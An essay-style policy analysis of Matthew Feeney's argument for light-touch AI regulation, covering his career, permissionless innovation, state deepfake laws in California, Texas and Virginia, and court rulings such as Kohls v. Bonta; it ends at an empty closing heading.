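# Matthew Feeney's case for light-touch AI regulation in the United States

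## Who Feeney is and what he means by light-touch regulation

Matthew Feeney is a British-American writer on technology policy who argues for light-touch regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). By this he means that people should be free to build and sell AI without first getting government permission. If an AI product does harm, he would have courts and agencies apply existing law, and he would add a new rule only for a specific harm that existing law does not cover. His position is part of an older debate in American technology policy over whether government should act before a new product reaches the public or wait for evidence that it hurts people.

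Feeney has two degrees in philosophy from the University of Reading. According to the Cato Institute's short biography, *Matthew Feeney*, he worked early in his career for the Liberal Democrats (a centrist British party), the Institute of Economic Affairs (a free-market think tank in London), the *American Conservative* and *Reason*, a libertarian magazine whose website he helped to edit. By October 2014 he was a policy analyst at Cato, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Robohub's *Livestream Cato Institute on policy implications of self driving cars* (2014) lists him as the moderator of a panel there. In 2018 he became director of Cato's new Project on Emerging Technologies.

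Feeney moved back to London in July 2022 after ten years in or near Washington, he told peers that December (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2022). By then he was head of technology and innovation at the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank. He said goodbye to the Centre on Bluesky on 3 January 2025, and five days later he was in his first week as advocacy manager of Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against state surveillance. His Bluesky profile still listed that job in November 2025, but by June 2026 Big Brother Watch's *Our team* no longer included him and listed Jack Coulson as head of advocacy. It is unclear where Feeney works now.

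Everything Feeney wrote as a Cato employee came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and so before chatbots came to dominate arguments about AI. That work includes a 2021 paper on deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. His first big intervention in Britain also came before ChatGPT. *A censor's charter?* (Feeney, 2022), published that September, urged the government to scrap or seriously amend the Online Safety Bill, which would make websites answerable for harmful content. His report on AI for the Centre for Policy Studies followed in 2023. The newer systems do not seem to have changed his attitude. In 2024 he hoped that people would one day see the news of a London cinema dropping an AI-written film as evidence of "misguided luddite nonsense", and he thought teachers who tried to police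 AI would do about as well as teachers who banned calculators. These remarks concern social attitudes and schooling, so they don't establish his views on law.

### What he said when the Cato project began

The Cato Institute advertised the project in *Emerging Technologies*, an invitation to an online briefing that mentioned "potential roadblocks from regulators and concerns from civil libertarians". Feeney described the project in *Emerging Tech (with Matthew Feeney)*, a 2018 episode of the podcast *Free Thoughts*, when it was a few months old and he was its only member of staff. He had limited it to five areas, with subjects including AI, driverless cars, drones and data privacy. He chose them because too few people at Cato were writing about them and because he thought libertarians had something new to say. He found AI exciting but also awkward for libertarians, who had so far said little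 about it. On drones, he had written about police surveillance from the air but hardly at all about delivery or building inspection, which raise quite different policy questions.

Feeney started from a presumption of freedom and wanted to keep coercion to a minimum. He thought people working on a new technology should ask for forgiveness more often than for permission. He would let government intervene where there was a very high risk of death or serious injury, and he wanted that standard to be hard to meet.

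One of his hosts, Aaron Ross Powell, pressed him on speed. Powell said that Facebook had reached everyone within a few years, while the printing press took far longer to put books in people's hands, so a government that waits for harm may act too late. Feeney asked what it would be too late for. His favourite historical warning was the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of a steam-powered vehicle on the road. He also cited an 1859 *New York Times* editorial against the telegraph and a 1913 article that blamed the telephone for bad manners. He concluded that people exaggerate threats and overlook what they lose by acting on them. Feeney argued that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, could truthfully report few drone accidents if it kept drones on the ground, but the country would have given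 up a more inventive economy. Driverless cars, he said, would kill some people and, if they drove better than humans, save thousands a year. The deaths would make the news at once, but the lives saved would take years to show up in the data.

Feeney's better argument is about drafting. He said that identifying a danger is not the same as having a good rule against it, and asked whether lawmakers who fear an AI running amok across the world's servers would pass an act saying that nobody may build one. The argument works against vague bills, but less well against Powell's harder case of a pandemic that starts with somebody editing genes in a garage. Feeney replied about AI and social media and did not address the pandemic. Learning from mistakes works for steam engines and early aeroplanes, where each accident was limited and the next designer could study it. Those examples don't show whether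 it works for a technology whose first serious accident might be very large, and neither do a handful of silly nineteenth-century laws. Feeney's own bar also requires somebody to estimate the risk of death or injury before the product is in use, and he did not say who would do that.

### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

The standard names for the two sides come from *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), a book by Adam Thierer that Feeney admires. Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, divided technology policy by what he called "the permission question", whether developers must get officials' approval before they develop and release a new technology. Under the precautionary principle, as he defined it, government should curtail or forbid an innovation until its developers can prove that it will not harm people,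 institutions, laws or cultural norms. Permissionless innovation instead puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. People may experiment with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that the invention will seriously harm society, and government can deal with other problems later, if they arise.

Thierer relied heavily on the history of the internet. Until 1989 its users could not use it commercially, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending electronic mail for profit over its forerunner, the ARPAnet, was antisocial and illegal. Nobody at the time could see what was being lost, because the shops, search engines and social networks that the ban prevented did not exist. Economists call such a loss an opportunity cost, and Feeney had the same loss in mind when he talked about grounded drones.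 But a network that carries messages is a favourable case for permissiveness, and the example does not show that a drug or an aircraft would have done as well under the same default. Thierer gives this weakness little attention.

Feeney clearly shares the view. In the podcast he called Thierer's book excellent and borrowed its author's distinction between technologies "born free", which regulators have not caught up with, and those "born captive" inside an existing regime. But he used the phrase "permissionless innovation" there only as the book's title, and he described his own position as a presumption of freedom. AI can fall into either category, since a program that reads X-rays enters a field that already has a regulator, while a general-purpose chatbot does not.

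Three more terms recur in the argument. Ex ante rules apply before a firm releases or uses a product. The FAA's clearance requirement for drone tests is one example, and Feeney recalled that Amazon tested its delivery drones in England because the FAA had not cleared such tests in the United States. Ex post rules impose liability or punishment after harm occurs. A man who flies a drone up to a neighbour's bedroom window, for example, may face a lawsuit or a charge under a peeping Tom law. Sector-specific rules cover one field of use and come from the body that already oversees it. When the Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its $99 home genetic test, it applied the rules for medical products and did not need a general statute on genetics companies. Sector-specific rules can be ex ante or ex post, and they can be severe, as with the 23andMe order, which Thierer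 cites as a threat to innovation.

Feeney opposes ex ante duties largely because of how firms respond to them. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that a website cannot easily tell whether a reader is a child or an adult. He said a rational company facing large fines for exposing children to harmful material would therefore assume that all its users were children and remove much that adults may lawfully read. He allowed that protecting children might justify this loss, and said lawmakers should decide.

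Light-touch regulation still leaves a role for law. Thierer counts "targeted enforcement of existing legal norms" among the best answers to social problems, and he puts special trust in the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. Laws against fraud, for example, still apply when someone commits it with a new machine. Feeney made a similar argument about drones. He thought their threat to privacy was less novel than people supposed, given the criminal statutes and the tort system (the part of civil law under which injured people sue for damages). Both men object to requiring approval in advance and to passing new statutes out of fear of harms that have not yet happened.

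### Whether the contrast is fair to precaution

Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University think this vocabulary is slanted against precaution. Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* summarizes their white paper. They define precaution as a government considering possible harms and acting before it is fully certain, which is much milder than requiring inventors to prove that their work is harmless. Hardly any product could pass the stricter test, so a writer who treats it as the only form of precaution can easily argue against precaution. Rosner and Bakir object to straw men of this kind, and to policymakers in Washington and London who talk as though caution were luddism.

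They also deny that a country must choose between innovation and regulation. As evidence, they point to the European Union's draft AI law, which proposed to ban a few uses, such as subliminal techniques that could lead people to harm and social scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in unrelated parts of life. For other systems it relied on voluntary codes of conduct and transparency requirements, which any follower of Thierer could accept. Legal scholars still disagree on this question. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, accepts that new technology sometimes needs new law but argues, citing Thierer, that "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification" more often than not. It also cites Anu Bradford, a legal scholar who in 2024 called the trade-off between regulation and innovation a false choice.

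The best reply to Rosner and Bakir is that the law has to start from some default. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer grants that many hybrid approaches lie between his two poles, but says the crucial issue is where the law begins. A regulator who cannot tell whether a system is dangerous must either let it go ahead or hold it back, and a mixed statute like the European one sets that default separately for each class of system. Thierer did not invent the strict doctrine, either. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a bill in the Hawaii legislature that would bind the state to the precautionary principle in AI, and whose definition of the principle "shifts the burden of proof to those who want to undertake an innovation".

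One bill in one state is weak evidence about regulators in general. On the European draft, Rosner and Bakir seem to be right that a legislature can ban some uses and regulate the rest lightly. Feeney's position allows for that. He said in the podcast that lawmakers should hesitate to write rules for a technology because it is new, but that he did not mean they should never do it.

### Private builders and the state

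Feeney has himself called for rules in advance when the government is the one using the technology. He expected police drones to multiply and improve, and wrote a paper on the policies that should be in place before they did. In the podcast, he wanted firm checks on autonomous weapons and automated surveillance as well as freedom for AI developers. His reason was that the government can coerce people. Amazon and Google may know an uncomfortable amount about their customers, but they cannot arrest anybody, and a customer who minds can go elsewhere, as he did when he chose ProtonMail over Gmail. Nobody can opt out of a police camera that matches the faces in a crowd against a watchlist. He has raised this concern throughout his career. Reason published his warning that a surveillance tool of the first Trump administration could be turned on American citizens too, he and David Bier wrote a critical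 paper on the border agency's drones, and European Students For Liberty's *Matthew Feeney* lists facial recognition among his subjects. His last known employer, Big Brother Watch, campaigns against the live use of facial recognition. His podcast hosts complicated the distinction between company and state by pointing out that the government may later obtain whatever Amazon collects by subpoena or warrant. Feeney agreed that a company can do little against a valid court order, but he would still limit the government's access to the data rather than companies' collection of it.

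## Why Feeney would try existing law first

Feeney made his fullest case for relying on existing law in *Deepfake Laws Risk Creating More Problems Than They Solve* (2021). The Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, released the paper through its Regulatory Transparency Project. Feeney argued that deepfake technology is new but the problems it creates are not, so lawmakers should add only narrow rules against particular harms. He reasoned that people have forged images for almost as long as they have taken photographs, and that courts and the public learned to cope. He also argued that deepfakes have good uses that a broad law would hinder, and that private firms have their own motives for catching fakes.

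### Old forgeries and the right to privacy

Feeney begins in 1840, when the French photographer Hippolyte Bayard staged a picture in which he appeared to have killed himself, only two years after the first photograph of a human being. Photography was then a skill for inventors. George Eastman's first Kodak camera later made it accessible to amateurs, since it came loaded with film that customers could send back to the factory. In 1890 Samuel Warren and the future Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis responded to snapshots and newspaper gossip with an article calling for a right to privacy. Feeney finds their worries quaint now that billions of people upload pictures of their homes and food.

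His main political example, from 1950, shows that voters could be deceived about a candidate long before AI. After Senator Millard Tydings challenged Joseph McCarthy's claims about communists in the American government, McCarthy's allies circulated a fake photograph of Tydings with Earl Browder, the leader of the US Communist Party. The picture may be part of why Tydings lost his seat.

*The Right to Privacy* supports Feeney's case less than he suggests. Brandeis and Warren did write that the common law "grows to meet the demands of society", and they expected judges to make most of the changes. But they wrote because existing doctrine had fallen short. When people had to sit for a portrait, a court could find that a photographer who sold extra copies had broken a contract or a confidence. A stranger with a fast camera had no such agreement with the people he photographed, so Brandeis and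 Warren asked courts to recognize a right enforceable against anyone. They also thought criminal penalties desirable, which would have required legislation.

Most legal scholars trace the ideas behind modern privacy rights to that article, according to the Media Law Handbook. The adaptation that Feeney admires therefore included new legal protection. The original concern still applies despite billions of uploads, since people who post their own pictures have chosen to do so. Warren and Brandeis held that a person's right to privacy ends when they publish the facts themselves or consent to their publication, and the victim of a fake sex video has done neither.

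### Whether deepfakes differ in kind

Feeney concedes that deepfake software makes convincing forgery much easier, but he does not think the problem is new. The obvious objection is that a court can deal with one forger who spent days on a photograph, but not so easily with thousands of anonymous people who each need a few minutes. The printing press raised a similar difficulty. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, recounts in *Law Proofing the Future* how the English Crown found that punishing printers after publication came too late, because the copies had already spread. The Crown then began to license printers and appointed censors to read books before release. Punishment after the fact can therefore fail when there is too much to police, but a government that accepts this argument may end up with censorship.

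Goldberg (2025), in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, also concludes that deepfakes in election advertising pose a different kind of risk, though cheap mass production is not his reason. He studied 25 legislative hearings in ten states and compared the dangers legislators described with those older laws address. The older laws dealt mainly with voter intimidation, conspiracies against people's rights, robocalls, fraudulent fundraising and interference with support for candidates. Legislators who discussed the new laws worried about election security, their own reputations and whether voters could get true information. Goldberg found little overlap and concluded that new laws were necessary. He comes closest to an argument from scale when he says deepfakes are "unrestrained by geography" and, like campaign mailers, cheap to distribute in local races where no newspaper is left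 to correct them.

Goldberg found a gap in the law rather than a new harm. The Tydings photograph would probably have fallen into much of the same gap. His study therefore doesn't contradict Feeney's history, but it weakens the inference that laws that were adequate for old forgeries will be adequate for new ones. Goldberg adds that defamation law, the obvious fallback, sets too high a standard to be useful during a campaign. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, however. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as a category of unprotected speech, so a legislature needs a better reason for a ban than that voters would be better off with the truth.

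Feeney's definition of a deepfake is more dated than his historical account. He ties the term to generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fake data and a second tries to detect it, and both improve through the competition. Newer image and video generators have largely replaced this technique. The change doesn't undermine his argument, because none of his four reasons depends on how the software works, but a statute that copied his definition might not cover deepfakes made with newer generators. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, warn that rules tied to a technique go out of date and invite evasion. When European law targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which could create comparable or greater risks. Wang and Barocas would generally regulate uses and consequences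 instead, which is close to Feeney's own conclusion. But newer generators have also made forgery cheaper and easier, which strengthens the objection from volume.

### Good uses and private detection

Feeney's most persuasive example of a good use of deepfakes is *Welcome to Chechnya*, a 2020 HBO documentary about gay Chechens, who risk torture or death if their sexuality becomes known. The filmmakers used deepfakes to disguise them instead of showing them in silhouette. Feeney also mentions a synthetic recording of the speech President Kennedy was due to give in Dallas on the day he was killed, and *Sassy Justice*, a comedy by the creators of *South Park* with a deepfaked Donald Trump. These examples are good reasons not to ban deepfakes or burden everyone who uses them, but they don't justify tolerating sexual deepfakes of people who never agreed to appear in them, and Feeney welcomed a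 narrow state law against those.

Feeney's evidence for private remedies comes mostly from journalism. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* set up a committee to help its newsroom identify fakes, and Reuters and the *Washington Post* took steps of their own. Agence France-Presse and several fact-checking groups used Assembler, a detection tool from Jigsaw, a Google incubator. News organizations that repeatedly fall for fakes will lose their reputations, and Feeney reasonably expects demand for detection to grow as fakes spread.

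That incentive is weakest where the abuse is most common. Feeney cites research finding that pornography was the most common kind of deepfake and that 94 percent of it was on websites dedicated to such material. He admits that detection tools "can do nothing for those who do not wish to use them". He also describes the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, whose health suffered after a fake pornographic video of her spread online. A detector might have proved that the video was fake, but it would not have stopped people from sharing it.

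### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing deepfakes exist, a liar can also dismiss genuine footage as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Feeney raises this problem himself. In 2019 a sex tape appeared to show a Malaysian minister with a rival's male aide, in a country where same-sex acts are illegal. The minister's allies, including the prime minister, called it a deepfake, although experts could find no evidence that it was. Even this problem fits Feeney's history, since *Newsweek* warned in 1990 that "electronic photography" would let Chinese officials claim that authentic pictures of atrocities were fake.

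The liar's dividend supports Feeney's case against broad legislation, because a law against making deepfakes would not stop a politician from dismissing real footage as fake. But it weakens his claim that society and private detection will cope, because people may keep doubting a video after tests indicate that it is real. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo appeared in a video at the end of 2018 after months out of sight, and some viewers suspected a deepfake. Two detection tests found that the footage was probably authentic, but the rumours continued, and soldiers attempted a coup in January 2019. Feeney says that the rumours fostered political uncertainty, though he does not show that they caused the coup.

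The size of the effect is uncertain. Goldberg cites an experiment by Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues in which a mock candidate could discredit damaging text by claiming it was fake, but could not discredit damaging video. That is reassuring about video, the kind of evidence Feeney had in mind, but it may not last as people learn how good fake video has become. Goldberg also cites a 2020 study by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, which found no evidence that political deepfakes misled participants. However, the deepfakes left many participants unsure what was true, which lowered their trust in news on social media.

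### Fraud, hiring and medical software

One can extend Feeney's reasoning about forged media to other uses of AI by asking which law already covers the harm and what that law misses, though the three cases below are not his own.

The first is fraud. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without proving that a seller meant to deceive. Dickinson thinks this law and the common law of fraud are enough for online trickery. He puts "Deep Fakes" in the heading of that discussion, but his examples are fake countdown timers, hidden subscription boxes and similar sales tricks. They show that the FTC can police a deceptive shop, but finding an anonymous caller with a cloned voice is harder. Even finding the caller would not settle whether the AI's developer is also responsible. Wang and Barocas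 describe it as an open question whether and when AI developers should be liable for what their systems generate.

In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination whether a manager or a computer program rejects the applicant. Regulators were applying employment, credit and housing rules to predictive software years before ChatGPT. However, Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments have not specified in technical terms what developers and employers must do to avoid liability for biased software. The many statistical measures of bias are mutually incompatible, so a program may pass one test and fail another. Feeney's approach would favour clearer guidance under Title VII over a new statute on AI.

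The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of medical software to register their establishments and the devices they sell. Registration covers AI inside a device, but not the general-purpose model it may be built on. Hadfield notes that outsiders who test a proprietary model find it hard to tell whether its developer has since changed it. Even a regulator familiar with the device may therefore know little about the underlying model, which is the part most likely to change.

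The fraud and medical gaps both concern the developer of a general-purpose model. Courts usually limit liability to harms that a defendant could have foreseen, and Wang and Barocas observe that courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes planned by phone. They also expect costly litigation when one firm builds a model and another adapts it, because the two contributions are hard to separate afterwards. Existing law works best against the business that puts AI to a particular use, which substantially supports Feeney's case but leaves the developer's responsibility unclear.

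### Old legal principles and transformative AI

Dickinson offers a more developed defence of existing law than Feeney does. He argues that when a chatbot defames someone, a court must decide who published the statement and whether they were at fault, but need not decide whether a machine can be an author. To show that a mechanical slip can be libel, he cites a 1983 Georgia case about a telephone directory that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". On his account, an AI developer is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the developer learned of it and kept publishing it despite a chance to correct it.

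Existing law is harder to apply to accidents. A self-driving car may swerve to avoid an obstacle that is not there, and the injured person may be unable to prove whether the code, the training data or something else caused the error. Dickinson concedes that the usual ways of proving fault can fail with such systems. He suggests that courts could leave the loss to private insurance, make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, or presume carelessness from the kind of accident. A federal court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify a precise software bug. Dickinson is right that judges have ways to handle this problem. But his options would place the cost on different people, and manufacturers cannot plan for that cost because no court has yet chosen among them.

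Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that AI will remain this familiar kind of problem. She argues that if it develops as its builders expect, governments will not regulate it effectively "just through normal legal methods". She would keep courts and ordinary rules but add the records they need to work. Companies must already register an address where someone can serve legal papers. An AI agent that signs contracts, hires people and sets prices may have no such address, and a person it harms may not know whose agent it is. Hadfield would require agents to register, and under some liability rules that registration would publicly link each one to a responsible person or business. She would also require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to tell the government confidentially about their training data, safety tests and known risks.

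Dickinson and Hadfield both start from how little governments know. Dickinson relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, much of it never written down. No legislature can collect it, so Dickinson wants lawmakers to hold back. But Hadfield is concerned with knowledge that a few companies already hold, such as the results of their own tests. Hayek's argument does not rule out a government asking for those results, and on this point she has the better case. Her model registry would do more than collect information, however. Commercial buyers who failed to check a model's registration would face penalties, and officials could halt the model's use by suspending its registration.

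Feeney's paper came out five years before Hadfield's, but his preference for narrow rules against specific harms suggests he would be more open to her proposal for registering agents than to her model registry. Registering agents would help people who have been harmed and cannot find anybody to sue, which is a definite gap in existing law. The model registry is harder to reconcile with his approach because it would impose duties on developers before anyone had identified a particular harm.

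## State AI laws: what Feeney accepts and what he opposes

Feeney's 2021 paper on deepfakes also contains his most detailed judgments on legislation. He objected to a California law and a Texas law on election deepfakes, and welcomed a Virginia law on sexual deepfakes. He also discussed two bills in Congress, one aimed at deepfakes that further illegal acts and one that would require creators to label their deepfakes.

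### Election deepfakes in California and Texas

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) bars people from distributing deceptive images, audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election. It applies only if the distributor acts with actual malice, a libel-law term that roughly means knowing that something is false or not caring whether it is, and intends to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. The fake must also look or sound authentic to a reasonable person. A label stating that the material "has been manipulated" makes it lawful, and satire and parody need no label. Only the candidate can sue, and must prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require.

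Texas's SB 751 (Texas Legislature, 2019) makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, if the maker intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. The maximum sentence is a year in jail. Feeney thought the law cruder than California's because it has no exemption for satire. However, it defines a deepfake video as one "created with the intent to deceive", which gives a satirist some defence. It also covers only video, so it would not apply to a cloned voice on the telephone.

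Feeney objected to both laws on First Amendment grounds. Political speech, in which he included speech that ridicules or embarrasses a candidate, is arguably what the Constitution protects most strongly. A state that restricts it must show a compelling interest, and he thought neither state had done so. He also feared that broadcasters "and many others" would turn away political advertising to avoid liability. Broadcasters were a poor example, because AB 730 exempts radio and television stations that are paid to air deceptive material. The fear is more realistic for individuals and small groups who share campaign videos and cannot afford a lawsuit, even one they would win.

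AB 730 temporarily replaced an older California rule that Feeney did not mention. That rule barred campaigns from using a photograph with a candidate's image superimposed on it unless they labelled it as inaccurate. It applied year-round, and any registered voter could ask a court to block the picture. The fake photograph of Senator Tydings with a communist leader is the kind of picture it addressed. The rule supports Feeney's point that American institutions had dealt with forged pictures before, but California had done so with a special statute on political fakes, which is the kind of law he opposes.

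### Why he preferred Virginia's law

Virginia punishes people who spread sexual deepfakes to "coerce, harass, or intimidate". Feeney welcomed this narrow focus and the law's protection for internet providers, though he noted that federal law already protected them. He wanted to wait a few years to see whether Virginia's law had unintended consequences.

Most of Virginia's law was not new. The Virginia Code's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2014) already made it a crime to spread nude images of another person without authority, and it had the same wording on intent and a clause on internet providers. The law now also covers any recognizable person whose image someone used to make a fake, according to the text on WomensLaw, a legal information site. Virginia therefore did almost exactly what Feeney recommends, closing a gap in an existing offence with a short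 addition. The law is even narrower than he described, because it covers only the dissemination and sale of such material, not its creation.

That narrowness can leave out people who harm a victim without meaning to coerce, harass or intimidate her. Someone may post a fake sex video of a colleague to amuse strangers, or sell it for money. Many of the people who supply websites dedicated to deepfake pornography may never think about the victim.

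### The federal bills and the case against labels

Senator Ben Sasse's Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018, as Feeney described it, would have made it illegal to create a deepfake to facilitate criminal or tortious conduct, or to knowingly distribute one. Feeney did not clearly support or oppose the bill. It links the offense to a recognized wrong, as he wanted, but "tortious" conduct ranges widely, from defamation to trespass.

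He was much harder on Representative Yvette Clarke's 2019 bill, which would have required people who make deepfakes to label them. Makers of satire and other lawful videos would have had to comply, and he thought the labels would spoil the realism that makes such work appealing. The requirement would not have stopped someone trying to disrupt an election, because software can remove the labels automatically.

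This argument is strong against labelling fakes but weaker against marking genuine recordings. Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, discussed that option with Feeney on a 2021 panel, the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 168*. Companies such as Truepic build tools that authenticate a picture when the camera takes it, so that later changes can be detected. A forger gains nothing by removing such a mark if viewers expect genuine footage to have one. Chesney doubted that enough cameras would ever include the technology for viewers to expect this, and he saw serious constitutional problems in forcing platforms to filter uploads. He still thought authentication would help in some settings, such as proving in court that a recording is real.

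Chesney and the legal scholar Danielle Citron had also proposed changing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that usually protects websites from liability for what their users post. A website would keep this protection only if it took "reasonable steps" against illegal uses. Feeney answered that the largest companies would help decide which steps counted as reasonable, while smaller rivals might lack the tools to detect deepfakes. He also expected websites to remove lawful material as a precaution. On the panel, Chesney admitted that he might be persuaded. Feeney was more receptive to an idea he attributed to Senator Mark Warner, under which a website would lose its protection for a deepfake that a court had already found defamatory.

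### The tests behind his verdicts

Feeney never set out his criteria as a list, but he kept returning to the same five questions:

- Does the law address a specific harm?
- Does it apply only to people who intend that harm?
- Does it restrict speech that the First Amendment protects?
- What does it cost people who use the technology lawfully?
- Is it likely to stop anyone who means to do damage?

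Suppose a comedian posts a satirical deepfake of a candidate for governor 20 days before the election. In California the video falls within the 60-day period but is exempt as satire. The candidate could still sue, arguing that it is not satire, and the court would have to give the case priority. In Texas the video falls within the 30-day period, and the comedian may well hope to influence the result. His freedom depends on whether a prosecutor and a jury believe that he did not mean to deceive anyone. Clarke's bill would require him to label the video.

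All five of Feeney's tests support leaving the comedian alone. Ridicule is not a harm that the law should prevent, the comedian does not intend to deceive, and his video is political speech. A ban would burden him and do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from spreading a serious forgery. If somebody cut out the punchline and added a false election date, the first four tests would support a law against the edited video, but the fifth would still count against one because the culprit might be anonymous or abroad. Feeney does not explain how to weigh the tests when they conflict. He also applies the fifth test unevenly, using it against Clarke's bill but not against Virginia's law, although people who post fake pornography can hide just as easily.

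Feeney's overall view of the state laws is unclear. He wrote that those enacted so far had "fortunately been narrowly targeted", and that *Sassy Justice* and the Chechnya documentary would be legal under them. A few lines earlier, he said that most deepfake legislation, proposed or passed, would do more harm than good. The two statements are compatible if the harmful legislation is mostly unpassed bills, but he then condemned two of the three enacted laws he examined. Most likely, he thinks a narrow law can still be bad if it restricts political speech.

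### What the courts have struck down

On the panel, Feeney predicted that election deepfake laws "will not last too long once they eventually get challenged". He has been partly right. Courts have struck down closely related laws, but those rulings did not cover the two he criticized, AB 730 and SB 751.

The California litigation began with a parody advertisement that Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and in September he signed two new laws. One of them, AB 2839, applied from 120 days before an election and in some cases until 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Kohls posted his video about 100 days before the vote, which was too early for the older AB 730 to apply but within the period AB 2839 covered. AB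 2839 also let anyone who received a deceptive video sue over it, and it required satirists to add a label.

In August 2025, John Mendez, a federal district judge in California, struck down AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He applied strict scrutiny because the law treated speech differently according to its content. Under that test, a state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But he found that the law covered far too much speech and favoured one side of an argument, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped. He also thought the label for satire could fill the whole screen and "would kill the joke".

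Mendez also described laws that might survive. A state could punish false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with their voting, or false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could allow only harmed candidates to sue. These suggestions are close to Feeney's conclusion that lawmakers should target specific harms. Mendez also accepted evidence that crowdsourced fact-checking was already working at scale, even though California's expert had testified that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract.

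The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to deal with deceptive election content. Mendez blocked it for a different reason, holding in his *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that Section 230 preempted it, without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. California appealed in September 2025, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The page listed no appeals court decision as of August 2026.

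AB 730 is still in force. It was due to expire in 2023, but the state extended it to 2027, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026) has now extended it to 2031 and kept its exemption for satire. It already has some of the features Mendez wanted, since only candidates can sue and satirists don't have to label their work. It also applies to fakes that deceive people into voting for a candidate as well as against one. But a court would still have to apply strict scrutiny, and a candidate can win without proving that the fake changed a vote or damaged a reputation.

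In *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford* (2024), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals struck down subsection (b) of a Texas statute, which made it a crime to misrepresent the "true source" of a campaign message. The case concerned a Democratic activist accused of sending text messages that seemed to come from a Republican or conservative campaign. The deepfake offence is in a different subsection, (d), but Reason's *Deepfake Crackdowns Threaten Free Speech* treated the decision as the end of Texas's deepfake law.

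The ruling puts subsection (d), the deepfake offence, at risk. Like subsection (b), it requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and the judges found this wording far too broad because influencing elections "is the essence of political speech". But the deepfake offence also requires an intent to deceive, whereas subsection (b) covered even truthful messages. The lone dissenter, Judge Kevin Yeary, thought that even subsection (b) targeted a kind of fraud that the First Amendment may not protect, according to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024). His argument would be stronger for a video made to deceive.

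Feeney predicted the direction of these rulings better than their reasoning. He had said that the California and Texas laws served no compelling interest. The judges in both *Kohls* and *Stafford* found a compelling interest but objected to how much lawful speech the statutes covered. This difference matters to legislators because they can fix an overbroad law by redrafting it.

His other forecasts have also been fairly accurate. He expected states to take the lead, laws against sexual deepfakes to have the most public support, and Congress to pass nothing comprehensive. Congress has acted on sexually explicit deepfakes but has found other deepfakes harder to regulate, according to Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace*.

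### The case for a foreseeable harm standard

*Destined to Deceive*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues instead for regulating political deepfakes under a "foreseeable harm" standard, which it defends as workable, constitutional and rooted in existing tort law. In ordinary negligence cases, a careless driver is liable for injuries that a reasonable person would have foreseen, even if he meant no harm. A similar rule for deepfakes could hold people liable for spreading a convincing forgery without caring what it does. Many of them would escape liability under Feeney's approach because it emphasizes intent.

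The article also cites *Alvarez*, the Supreme Court's ruling on false statements, as support. The argument is plausible because the false speech governments may punish, such as fraud and defamation, usually involves a definite injury. A law that targets harm is therefore safer than one that targets falsehood.

Mendez objected that AB 2839 punished content merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm, which he called "speculative and prophylactic rather than remedial or concrete". A standard that punished people for foreseeable harm, even if the harm never happened, would invite the same objection. It would also endanger satire, since people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' parodies for real recordings and any satirist could foresee such mistakes. Foreseeability looks much better suited to sexual deepfakes. The harm to the victim is obvious to anyone who posts one, satire is rarely at stake,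 and the standard would cover the sellers and pranksters whom Virginia's wording may miss.

Neither approach addresses cases where the culprit can't be found. *Deepfake Torts* notes that tort law is poorly suited to anonymous makers and viral distribution, and it considers liability for businesses that help people create and circulate deepfakes. Feeney would probably oppose such liability, given his views on Section 230.

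### Frontier models and federal preemption

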